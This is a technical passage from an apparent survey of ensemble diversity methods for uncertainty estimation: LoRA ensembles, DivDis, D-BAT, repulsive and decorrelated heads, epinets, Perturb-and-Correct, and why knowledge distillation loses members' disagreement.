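Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) combined adapters with snapshot ensembling in *ST-LoRA*, saving four sets of adapters from one training run. Their task was segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image) to find and classify sweet peppers in a greenhouse. The full-rank ensemble they used for comparison also consisted of four snapshots from one fine-tuning run.

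They measured disagreement with a constant learning rate, with the usual snapshot cycles, and with those cycles plus randomly altered training images. Each cell below gives the figure for full fine-tuning first, then the figure for LoRA.

| Training | Mutual information, pepper pixels | Mutual information, average over classes | Label disagreement, pepper pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.086, 0.037 | 0.109, 0.056 | 11.8%, 6.8% |
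| Cycles | 0.056, 0.048 | 0.075, 0.076 | 8.9%, 6.9% |
| Cycles and altered images | 0.074, 0.079 | 0.086, 0.102 | 13.6%, 10.2% |

With a constant learning rate, the LoRA ensemble had about half the mutual information of the full-rank ensemble. With a cyclical one, it matched the full-rank ensemble when averaged over classes and exceeded it when averaged over all pixels, most of which show background. Its mutual information was still lower on the peppers themselves. The gap narrowed partly because the full-rank ensemble's disagreement fell. Farag and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning needed larger learning rates than those they used for both methods.

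Altering the images raised disagreement in both ensembles. The LoRA ensemble then showed slightly more disagreement on peppers, but the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. LoRA members predicted different labels less often in all three conditions, so their extra mutual information came from differences in confidence.

On images of tomatoes, an unfamiliar crop, LoRA's mutual information was slightly below the full-rank ensemble's. On drone images of cauliflowers, which look much less like the training data, disagreement in the full-rank ensemble collapsed while LoRA's kept growing. Farag and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning had moved all the snapshots away from the pretrained model in the same direction, leaving them with the same distorted features. LoRA's frozen weights would limit this distortion. But LoRA's disagreement was poorly placed within the image, and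 in the example they show it did not pick out the cauliflower plants.

### Random output layers

The source of randomness matters more when members share pretraining. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fully independent networks, changing the data order as well as the starting weights added only about 4% to the spread. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tested three sources of randomness in models fine-tuned from one checkpoint: random starting values for the output layer, a different data order, and a random tenth of the data for each model. Some experiments trained only an output layer on top of CLIP, an image model, while others fine-tuned all the weights of small language models.

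Models trained with different data orders or data samples agreed almost as much on shifted data as on familiar data, even though their accuracy had dropped. Disagreement grew much more under shift when the models started with different random output layers, which is why only those models reliably produced the agreement-on-the-line pattern. The table gives the average percentage error in predicting performance on shifted data from agreement.

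| Source of variety | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random output layers | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Random tenth of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

This disagreement seems odd because, by the convexity argument, heads on one frozen trunk approach the same weights with enough training. But these models were trained only lightly, so they could retain traces of their random starting values. Those traces might account for part of the disagreement, which would still be useful for estimating accuracy, but longer training could reduce it.

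The study treats LoRA and full fine-tuning as equivalent because they showed similar trends. Its finding about data order is consistent with the Hydra Ensembles results, in which varying only the data order produced almost no mutual information.

### Independent pretraining or independent fine-tuning

Much of the conflict over LoRA ensembles comes from studies using different full ensembles as baselines. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compare LoRA ensembles with networks that share no training. Mühlematter and colleagues use copies fine-tuned separately from one pretrained model, and Farag and colleagues use snapshots from a single fine-tuning run. In the last two baselines, the members share their pretraining, so they lack any disagreement that independent pretraining would have added.

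In the 170-million-parameter network, the high-rank LoRA pair kept 47% of the spread of full copies from the same checkpoint, but only 18% of the independent pair's spread. The full copies themselves kept only 38% of the independent pair's spread. LoRA could therefore equal full fine-tuning, as the favorable studies report, and still lose most of the disagreement between independently pretrained models.

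The baseline cannot explain everything, because LoRA also fell well short of the full copies in that experiment. The tasks also differed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' adapters continued the original training with a frozen output layer, so they had nothing new to learn and no randomly initialized output layer to make them differ. A skin lesion classifier has to learn new classes and usually gets a new output layer, so ensemble members may differ more. Nobody has compared LoRA, full fine-tuning and independent pretraining on the same new task and the same shifted data.

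The right baseline depends on what the ensemble is meant to reveal. For someone committed to one pretrained model, separately fine-tuned copies show what the fine-tuning data left undetermined. They cannot show what pretraining left undetermined, and neither can reward models that share pretraining. If a pretrained language model has absorbed a gender stereotype that another pretraining run would have avoided, every adapter starts with that stereotype, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the pretraining data required it.

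## Training members to disagree

Ordinary training rewards each member of an ensemble only for fitting the labels, so members that share weights or pretraining tend to make similar predictions. Several methods add an explicit source of disagreement. Some change the loss, one gives the network random numbers as an extra input, and another randomly alters a trained network and then repairs it. These methods can usually produce as much disagreement as the designer wants, but it is harder to show that the members disagree about questions the training data left open.

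### DivDis: independent predictions on unlabeled data

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed DivDis, which trains several heads on one trunk. To keep them from converging, it also uses unlabeled *target data*, which are inputs from the setting where the model will operate, and penalizes heads whose predictions on those inputs are related. If head *i* predicts the label $\hat y_i$, training minimizes

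$$\sum_i L_i+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary log loss, which makes every head fit the labeled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' labels across the target set. A high value means one head's label helps to predict the other's, so training lowers it. This differs from the mutual information that measures disagreement on a single input. The last term keeps each head's mix of labels close to an expected mix, *p*(*y*). Without it, a head could become independent of the others by giving every target image the same label.

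Suppose the labeled data show only cows on grass and camels on sand. A network can classify them perfectly by the animal or by the background. Let the target data contain all four combinations in equal numbers:

| Target image | Label from the background | Label from the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Camel | Cow |
| Camel on grass | Cow | Camel |

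If one head uses the background and the other uses the animal, the second head's label is still 50–50 once the first head's is known, so the mutual information between them is zero. If both use the background, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. It is also 0.693 nats if the second head always gives the opposite label to the first. A simple reward for disagreement would favor that reversed head, although it relies on the same feature as the first.

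In this example, if head 1 classifies by background and head 2 has fitted the labeled data, the penalty forces head 2 to classify by animal. Among the images that head 1 labels "cow", head 2 must label at least half "cow", because half of them are cows on grass. Among the images that head 1 labels "camel", head 2 can label at most half "cow". Independence requires the two shares to be equal, so both must be exactly half, which happens only if head 2 labels every cow "cow" and every camel "camel".

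The labeled data do not determine which head is right. DivDis therefore ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. In the example, one labeled image of a cow on sand would be enough to choose between the heads. If images were picked at random, about half of the labels would not help, because the heads agree on half of the images. Lee, Yao and Finn usually used two heads and 16 labels. A person can also choose a head without any target labels by comparing the parts of a training image that each head relies on.

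One test of this method used images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the labeled data, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. On the training image shown in the paper, both heads gave the same label, but one relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. One well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head.

In one bird classification test, every water bird in the labeled data had a water background and every land bird a land background. Accuracy was measured on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. An ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8%, and using labels to choose one of the two raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis scored 82.4%. Choosing between the independently trained networks would help little if both relied on the background. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, however,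 because DivDis also had unlabeled images in which the birds and backgrounds no longer matched.

### D-BAT: opposite predictions

D-BAT, a method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Agree to Disagree*, rewards opposite labels instead of independent ones. It trains complete networks one after another, because training them together proved unstable. It is therefore no cheaper to train than a deep ensemble, but the networks don't share an encoder that might already have discarded a useful feature. With two classes, the second network minimizes its ordinary loss plus a penalty on each unlabeled input:

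$$A=-\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that labels drawn from the two networks differ. If the first network predicts (0.9, 0.1), the penalty is 1.71 when the second predicts the same and 0.20 when it predicts (0.1, 0.9).

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where color and shape predict the label equally well. If the first network uses only color, and the unlabeled data cover the combinations of color and shape that are missing from training, the second network will use only shape. They also ran an experiment with colored digits, where each digit had its own color during training and a random color in the test. An ordinary network scored 12.3%, close to guessing. The better of two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%, so it must have learned shape.

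The two methods need different unlabeled data. In the cow example, D-BAT would work best with only the mismatched images, since a network that contradicts the background classifier on all of them is an animal classifier. DivDis would fail on that set because the animal and background classifiers would be exact opposites there. Their mutual information would be 0.693, and the penalty on mutual information would push the second head away from the right answer.

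This fits the findings of *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and Atanov, 2023). Both methods were highly sensitive to the unlabeled data. Each worked best within its own range of that data and could do much worse outside it. Training more members did not solve the problem. The best choice of architecture and pretraining also depended on the unlabeled data.

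D-BAT's second network can also satisfy the penalty without learning a new feature. It can learn to recognize the unlabeled images as a group, reverse the first network's answers on them, and copy its answers on everything else. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails to promote diversity when this is easier than learning a different feature. This may have happened in their experiment with joined digits and photographs. Accuracy was 73.3% when the unlabeled photographs showed cars and trucks, as in the test data, but 58.0% when they showed other things such as frogs and cats, compared with 50% for guessing.

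### Repulsive heads

Another approach pushes members apart throughout training. The direction in which such a method moves member *i* has two parts, which *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) expresses roughly as

$$\phi(f_i)=\nabla_{f_i}\log p(f_i\mid \mathcal D)-\mathcal R\big(\{\nabla_{f_i}k(f_i,f_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}\big)$$

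Here $f_i$ is the function the member computes and $\mathcal D$ is the training data. The first part moves the member toward functions that fit the data. The kernel *k* is a score that rises as two members become more similar, and $\mathcal R$ combines its gradients over the other members. Subtracting the result moves the member away from functions the ensemble already contains.

*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) applies this repulsion to the output heads of a pretrained network, which adds little computation. It warns that forcing the heads apart on the training data can make them fit those data poorly, so it recommends using unlabeled inputs from another source, or training images distorted so much that their labels no longer apply.

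### Why orthogonal weights can leave predictions unchanged

A designer might instead push the heads' weights apart. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, found a case where this did nothing. They gave a network 32 heads with two layers each. A head's first layer turned the network's features into 32 numbers, its activations, and its second layer turned these into class scores. One penalty pushed the first-layer weights of different heads toward right angles. The alternative acted on the activations:

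$$\Omega=\frac{1}{KD}\left\lVert \frac{1}{N}Z^{\top}Z-I\right\rVert_F^2$$

*Z* has *N* rows, one for each input, and *KD* columns, one for each of the *D* activations in each of the *K* heads. Each column has its mean subtracted, so $Z^{\top}Z/N$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The penalty is smallest when every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0, so that no activation helps to linearly predict another.

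Orthogonal weights can fail to make heads disagree because the second layer can undo the difference between their first layers. Suppose each head's first layer produces two activations, and the second head's first layer is the same as the first head's but rotates the result by 90 degrees. The two heads' first-layer weights are then orthogonal. If the second head's next layer reverses the rotation and the heads are otherwise the same, they make identical predictions.

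The experiment used the digits 0 to 4 for training and treated 5 to 9 as unfamiliar. In the table, activation diversity is one minus a standard similarity score that ignores rotations. Detection is the probability that disagreement is higher on a random unfamiliar digit than on a random familiar one.

| Trunk | Penalty | Activation diversity | Variance of predictions (× 1,000) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
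| Frozen | None | 0.015 | 0.124 | 88.8% |
| Frozen | Orthogonal weights | 0.015 | 0.117 | 88.7% |
| Frozen | Decorrelated activations | 0.520 | 0.722 | 94.4% |
| Trained with heads | None | 0.024 | 0.023 | 91.6% |
| Trained with heads | Orthogonal weights | 0.024 | 0.024 | 91.6% |
| Trained with heads | Decorrelated activations | 0.113 | 0.058 | 96.9% |

The rise from 0.015 to 0.520 overstates the change in behavior, because the penalty acts directly on the activations that this measure compares. The variance of the predictions rose about sixfold and differed greatly between runs. With a trainable trunk, it rose only 2.5-fold. Still, the penalty improved detection in both settings, and accuracy did not fall.

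On CIFAR-10 photographs, more diversity did not always improve detection of unfamiliar classes. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues put ten heads on a small network that had learned five of the ten classes with 81% accuracy. The variance of predictions on familiar images (again times 1,000) was 0.05 with orthogonal weights, 9.3 with decorrelated activations and 22.1 for ten separately trained networks. Using disagreement to detect the other five classes scored 64.4% with orthogonal weights, 59.1% with decorrelated activations and 66.6% with separately trained networks. Using a single network's confidence scored 62.3%.

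Decorrelation did improve detection scores on a stronger network, a ResNet-18 with 94% accuracy, from 84.3% to 85.8% for images similar to CIFAR-10 and from 89.2% to 91.2% for very different ones. But the highest class probability of the same single network already scored 85.9% and 90.9%, which agrees with Abe and colleagues' doubt that disagreement adds much to a network's own confidence. When the researchers made the penalty eight times as strong, detection fell to 76.5% and 83.3%, although measured diversity kept rising.

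In *DGRNet* (2026), Mohammadi, Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in accuracy when outlining brain tumors. They used several adapters on a shared network and penalized the adapters for being too similar. Overlap with the correct outlines was 85.8% without the penalty, 87.6% with a moderate one and 86.4% with one ten times as strong.

### Agreement on sharp images and disagreement on blurred ones

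All penalties on unfamiliar inputs require someone to choose those inputs. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, used a full ensemble to guide the choice. They trained five networks separately on satellite photographs and tested them on distorted images. The networks' mutual information was 0.023 on clean images, 0.263 under medium blur and 0.288 under strong blur. Blur also preserved the rough layout of each scene, so the researchers trained the heads to disagree on blurred images.

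They then froze a trained network, attached five heads and minimized

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}-0.3\,D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

$L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the heads' average log loss on clean images, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence among their predictions on blurred ones. Each training image had a 30% chance of being blurred. The networks were *spiking* networks, whose units send each other brief pulses. Such networks can use little energy on suitable hardware.

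For the transformer version of the network, the table shows how often mutual information was higher on an unfamiliar image than on a familiar one. The second set contains satellite images of land types absent from the training data.

| Ensemble | Aerial photographs | Unfamiliar land types |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Three networks with five ordinary heads each | 93.3% | 92.0% |
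| Three networks with five disagreeing heads each | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| One network with five disagreeing heads | 94.7% | 90.4% |

The three-network versions differ only in the loss, so the extra term made disagreement more useful. The improvement appeared on images that were not artificially blurred, which suggests that the heads learned more than a response specific to blur. One frozen network still did worse than five separate ones, especially on unfamiliar land types. The ranking also does not show that the three networks with disagreeing heads did worse than the five separate networks at a fixed threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, they wrongly accepted 25.8% of the aerial photographs, compared with 22.4% for the five separate networks.

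### The epinet: a random index and a fixed prior

The epinet, which Osband and colleagues introduced in the paper on joint predictions, can represent any number of members without a penalty for similarity. It is a small network attached to an ordinary one, the base network, and takes a list of random numbers *z*, called the *index*, as an extra input. The class scores are

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^{L}(\phi(x),z)+\sigma^{P}(\phi(x),z)$$

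where μ is the base network and φ(*x*) is a set of its features. The *prior network* $\sigma^P$ has random weights that never change, so its output varies with *z* from the start. The learnable part $\sigma^L$ starts close to zero. Training asks the total to fit the labels for every likely value of *z*, so the learnable part must largely cancel the prior's variation on the training data. The epinet's errors do not change the features of the base network, because the training procedure blocks that part of the gradient.

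Suppose that for one value of *z* the prior adds 0.8 to a class score on a training image. The learnable part can learn to add −0.8, which cancels it. On an unfamiliar image, the prior might add 1.5 while the learnable part adds only −0.3, so the score changes by 1.2. Another value of *z* would change the score by a different amount, so the predictions for the two values would disagree.

Keeping *z* fixed across inputs gives a consistent member that a user can follow. Extra members take little compute because the base network runs only once per input. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages over 1,000 values of *z* in an ImageNet model where the epinet is several orders of magnitude smaller than the base network. The design is still used, for instance in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

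The epinet's disagreement also depends partly on how the prior network is designed. Osband and colleagues say that the prior network's design, starting weights and scale can encode prior beliefs and are essential for good performance. A larger prior scale can increase disagreement away from the training data, even if that data stays the same.

### Perturb-and-Correct

Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, creates members from one finished network without further gradient training. For each member, the method adds a random change to the weights of a hidden layer, which alters that layer's activations from *h*(*x*) to $\tilde h(x)$. It then refits the next layer on a calibration set *S*, drawn from the data that trained the network:

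$$\min_{W,b}\sum_{x\in S}\big\lVert W\tilde h(x)+b-(W_0h(x)+b_0)\big\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert b-b_0\rVert^2$$

$W_0$ and $b_0$ are the next layer's original weights and offsets. The goal is to reproduce that layer's original outputs, so the calibration data need no labels. The terms with λ keep the repaired layer close to the original. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly.

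Suppose the next layer adds two hidden units that always have equal values in the calibration data. A random change multiplies the first unit by 1.5. To restore the sum with the smallest change, the repair sets the weights on the units to about 0.77 and 0.85. When both units equal 1, the result is again 1.5 × 0.77 + 0.85, or 2. On an unfamiliar input where only one unit is active, the original network gives 1, but the repaired network gives 1.15 for the first unit and 0.85 for the second. The calibration data fixed only the sum, so the member can weigh the two units differently on other inputs.

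Quint proves that the remaining change on a new input depends on how well the changes on the calibration data predict it. Disagreement is low where that prediction works, even if the input is unfamiliar. In two simulated robot tasks, disagreement rose with an input's distance from the calibration data, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.75. This also held within each degree of shift.

In a wider test on 11 simulated robots, the method was best at separating familiar movements from random ones on nine robots, and deep ensembles were best on one. In a separate study, it had a 99.8% probability of ranking a random movement above a familiar one for a four-legged robot, but only 34.3% for a humanoid, much worse than chance. These scores use total uncertainty, not disagreement alone.

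On CIFAR-10, Quint also compared the method with an epinet and SWAG:

| Method | Accuracy | Detection, similar images | Detection, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epinet | 95.8% | 88.1% | 92.2% |
| SWAG | 95.4% | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 96.6% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| Perturb-and-Correct | 95.6% | 91.6% | 95.1% |

Perturb-and-Correct had the best detection scores, although it used the entropy of the averaged prediction, not disagreement between members. Its members also didn't raise accuracy as separately trained networks did. On ImageNet, the repair raised detection from 72.5% to 76.5% for similar images and from 84.4% to 87.9% for very different ones. A detector that measured distance in the original network's features did better, at 78.8% and 92.6%.

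The method greatly reduces training time. The base CIFAR-10 network took 8,010 seconds to train, and making the ensemble added at most about 100 seconds, while training 50 separate networks would take roughly 400,500 seconds. With either method, ensembles of equal size took about the same time per prediction.

### Chosen disagreement and random seeds

Each method has a setting that changes how much its members disagree, such as the weight of a penalty, the scale of a prior or the size of a perturbation, so the level of disagreement partly depends on what the designer chose. Flexible networks can fit the training data and still give almost any label to an input far from that data, so a strong enough reward for disagreement could make members disagree nearly everywhere. Disagreement also doesn't necessarily improve predictions. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded language models for differing,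 the models' pooled predictions on familiar text barely improved.

Random seeds are an arbitrary source of disagreement too, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* describes the diversity of deep ensembles as incidental. Varying the seed also favors functions that training finds easily. In a synthetic task with three useful features, Lee, Yao and Finn found that independently trained networks all used roughly the same mix of features, while the DivDis heads relied on different ones. The agreement between the ordinary networks would have wrongly suggested that the data determined which feature to use.

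Deliberately giving ensemble members different settings can also produce disagreement that correlates with errors. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) gave heads on a frozen language model different adapter ranks, dropout rates and ways of summarizing the text. On restaurant reviews, with a small language model, the heads' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.25 with errors, compared with 0.20 for a deep ensemble. The heads were less accurate (68.2% against 71.1%), so the two correlations are measured on different sets of errors.

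The objection is strongest when someone reads the amount of disagreement as a probability. Measuring how much a model's behavior depends on its seed requires varying the seed, because only that samples the models the training procedure would return. A penalty is better suited to finding out whether a particular alternative exists. If one head classifies by the background and another by the animal, and both fit held-out familiar data, both functions are consistent with those data. The heads' disagreement doesn't show which function is more likely to be correct in a new setting, but a few labels from that setting can settle it.

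A designer can adjust how much the members disagree, so matching a full ensemble's average disagreement would be weak evidence that a method had preserved the ensemble's disagreement. A stronger test would compare which inputs the members disagree on and which labels they give. Anumasa and colleagues use five separate networks to select blur, which partly addresses which inputs the heads should disagree on, but their loss does not specify which labels the heads should give.

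## Distilling an ensemble's average prediction

All the methods so far compute several predictions for each input and compare them. Distillation instead trains one network, the *student*, to imitate a trained model or ensemble, the *teacher*, so that only the student is needed to make predictions. In the standard version, the student imitates the ensemble's average prediction, which doesn't show how much the members' predictions differed.

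### From model compression to soft targets

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) proposed compressing large ensembles into small models for devices with little computing power, such as hearing aids. They reported that compression usually reduced performance only slightly. The student learns from a *transfer set*, inputs that need no labels because the teacher provides the targets. Liu (2018) notes that new data from the training distribution would be ideal, but that training the teacher often uses up all the available data.

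Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all classes, called soft targets. Even tiny probabilities carry information. A teacher might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and reverse the two for another 2. Log loss almost ignores such small numbers, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them by dividing the class scores *z* by a *temperature* *T* above 1:

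$$q^{(T)}_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If $\bar p^{(T)}$ is the ensemble's average prediction, softened in the same way, and *y* is the true label, the loss on one input is

$$L=\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\big)-(1-\alpha)\ln q_y$$

The weight α balances imitating the ensemble against fitting the label, and the factor *T*² keeps the imitation term from shrinking as the temperature rises. Researchers still use this loss. For example, *Barnamala* (2026), a study of handwritten Devanagari characters, distils nine networks with *T* = 4 and α = 0.7.

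Hinton and colleagues tested the method on speech recognition. A single network correctly identified 58.9% of short stretches of sound, an ensemble of ten networks 61.1%, and the student 60.8%. The student achieved 86% of the ensemble's gain over the single network, with a tenth of the ensemble's computation per prediction.

### Why the disagreement drops out

Training changes the student's weights through the gradient of the loss with respect to its class scores, which is

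$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c}=\alpha T\big(q^{(T)}_c-\bar p^{(T)}_c\big)+(1-\alpha)\big(q_c-\mathbf 1[c=y]\big)$$

The ensemble affects the student only through its average prediction, $\bar p^{(T)}$. Two ensembles with the same average on every transfer input therefore produce exactly the same student if it starts from the same weights and gets the data in the same order. This holds even if the members of one ensemble contradict each other and the members of the other are all equally unsure.

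Matching each member separately doesn't help. *Paying more attention to snapshots of Iterative Pruning* (2020) describes an alternative loss that averages the student's KL divergence from each teacher. At a temperature of 1, that loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{MI}$$

The mutual information among the members does not depend on the student, so it adds nothing to the gradient. Disagreement therefore increases this loss without affecting what the student learns.

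At temperatures above 1, disagreement between members can affect the target if a method softens each member's prediction before averaging. Some methods do this, while others average first and then soften the result. Suppose two members predict (0.98, 0.02) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to (0.74, 0.26). At *T* = 4, softening them first gives the first class a target of 0.61, whereas two members that both predict (0.74, 0.26) give a target of 0.57. Students that match these targets will predict 0.86 and 0.74 respectively at *T* = 1. In this case the disagreement has made the student more confident, and a user could not distinguish its 0.86 from that of a student whose teachers all predicted 0.86.

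### What a perfect student would keep

A student that matched the average on every input would keep the ensemble's accuracy, calibration and total uncertainty, the last of which can be a useful warning. In Zamyatin and colleagues' full ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction rose from 0.136 nats on ordinary images to 0.593 on badly corrupted ones, and a perfect student's entropy would rise by the same amount. If disagreement mostly rises with the members' own uncertainty, as Abe and colleagues found, the student's entropy might also rank inputs in roughly the order the lost disagreement would.

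A student trained to match the ensemble's average prediction could not distinguish ambiguity in the input from disagreement among the members. It would also have no members of its own, so a new label could not be used to choose between them.

### How closely students match their teachers

In practice, students often fall well short of matching their teacher's predictions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish a student's accuracy from its *fidelity*, which is how closely it reproduces those predictions. They distilled five ResNet-56 networks into one on CIFAR-100, using only the imitation part of the loss. With ordinary image cropping and flipping and a temperature of 4, the student gave the same label as the ensemble on 84.5% of test images. The best of the many image alterations they tried raised this to 86%.

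Even these figures overstate how much the student learned from its particular teacher, because two accurate networks often agree anyway. As a control, Stanton and colleagues distilled students from a different, independently trained teacher. Those students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

The student's lack of capacity was not the main cause of its low fidelity. Fidelity was also low when the student had the same architecture as a single teacher, and making the student larger barely helped when the teacher was an ensemble. The problem also appeared with another type of network, on ImageNet, and in a text task.

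Another possibility was that the transfer set contained too little information to identify the teacher's function. With enough images, the student of a small digit classifier reached over 99% agreement with its teacher. More data helped much less on CIFAR-100. When Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images, a ResNet-56 student of a single teacher agreed with it more often on test images, but still less than 80% of the time. They also trained ensembles on half of CIFAR-100 and distilled them on the same half, the other half, or both. Including images the teachers had not seen improved fidelity, but the best agreement was only about 85%.

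Optimization was the more persistent obstacle. As the transfer set grew, students matched their teachers less well on the transfer set itself. For a small ResNet-20 copying a single teacher of the same design, agreement on the transfer set rose only from 78.95% after 300 epochs to 83.3% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given the student perfect agreement, but training did not reach them. The student reached nearly 100% only when its starting weights were a mixture with at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, which put it in the teacher's loss basin. An ensemble has no single set of weights that could be used this way.

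Fidelity still matters for uncertainty. Among students of ensembles, the one with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) similarly found that distillation brought language model students closer to their teachers, but that this closeness correlated little with performance. A student's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it reproduces even the ensemble's average uncertainty.

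### Matching on familiar inputs is not enough

A student that matches the average perfectly on the whole transfer set can still differ from it on other inputs. In the earlier example, the training photographs show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. One ensemble member classifies by background and the other by animal, and both give the correct class a probability of 0.9. The average is 0.9 on every training image, and a student that uses only the background can match it exactly. For a cow on sand, the members give "cow" probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, which average to 0.5. The student gives 0.1, so it is 90% sure that the cow is a camel. It has lost the ensemble's total uncertainty as well as the disagreement between its members.

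A different student might use both features and predict 0.5, but the two students would fit these training photographs equally well. Distillation is underspecified in the same way as ordinary training, with the teacher's outputs in place of the labels.

Soft targets can constrain a student's predictions on kinds of input it wasn't trained on. Hinton and colleagues distilled a large digit classifier into a smaller one and left every 3 out of the transfer set. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because its score for that class was too low. After they raised the score by a fixed amount, it misclassified only 14. The student had learned much of what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on other digits. However, they chose the correction using the test set. The shift was also mild, because the threes came from the same collection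 as the other digits.

An obvious remedy is to add unfamiliar inputs to the transfer set. Stanton and colleagues tried random noise and images from other sources, and both made the student worse on every measure. But they measured fidelity on ordinary test images, so their results don't show whether the extra inputs helped the student copy the ensemble's uncertainty on unfamiliar data.

### The multi-view theory

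The cow example assumes that the ensemble's probabilities on familiar images contain no trace of the second feature. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, analyze a case where the probabilities do contain such a trace. They argue that many images have several "views", features that are each enough to identify the class. For example, one can recognize a car by its wheels, headlights or windows.

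In their thought experiment, each of two classes has two features. 80% of the images contain both features of the correct class, and the other 20% contain only one. Every image also contains a faint trace of one feature of the wrong class. For example, a car's headlight might look a little like a cat's eye.

A network trained on labels quickly learns one feature per class, and which one depends on its random starting weights. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the images, including all those with both features and half of those with only one. Because the network already classifies these images correctly, further training does little to teach it the other features, and it memorizes the remaining 10% of the training images. Its accuracy on new images is 90%.

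Separate networks learn different features, so a large enough ensemble covers them all. For each class, the chance that five networks all learn the same feature is 1 in 16. The ensemble's average then contains information that the labels lack. On an ordinary image of class 1, the ensemble's scores for the two classes are in the ratio 2 to 0.1, where the 0.1 comes from a faint feature of class 2. A network that hasn't learned that feature would give 2 to 0. To reproduce the small score for every image, the student must learn both features of class 2.

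Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for many classes. A single network has an error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, where μ is a constant that depends on the data, while the ensemble and its student each have an error of at most 0.01μ. A student of a single network has an error of at most 0.26μ, because it learns its teacher's features and can also learn others on its own.

The proof assumes a two-layer network, a large number of classes, and two features per class that point in perpendicular directions and are equally easy to learn on average. It also assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution. These are strong assumptions, and real data may not meet them. The experiments still support the general idea. Ten ResNet-34 networks relied on different parts of the same car photographs, and ensembling did not help on synthetic data without several views.

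In this theory, a student can be more robust than a single network but give no warning that the data have shifted. Suppose a shift raises the share of images with only one useful feature from 20% to 60%. A single network's accuracy falls to 70%, while a student that has learned every feature still classifies nearly all images correctly. An ensemble would also do well, but its members would disagree on many of the single-feature images, which would alert a user to the shift.

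This loss does little harm if all the features remain reliable. It does more harm if one of them was only accidentally connected to the class, like the grass behind the cows. The student then learns the accidental feature along with the real one, and no member is left that relies only on the real one.

### Comparing several students

One might try to restore the disagreement by distilling the ensemble several times with different seeds. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten students this way from the same ten-member ensemble. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for four of their six network designs.

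| Network | One ordinary network | Ten ordinary networks, averaged | One student | Ten students, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 78.94% | 80.35% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.57% | 75.60% |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 82.51% | 83.36% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.75% | 84.87% |

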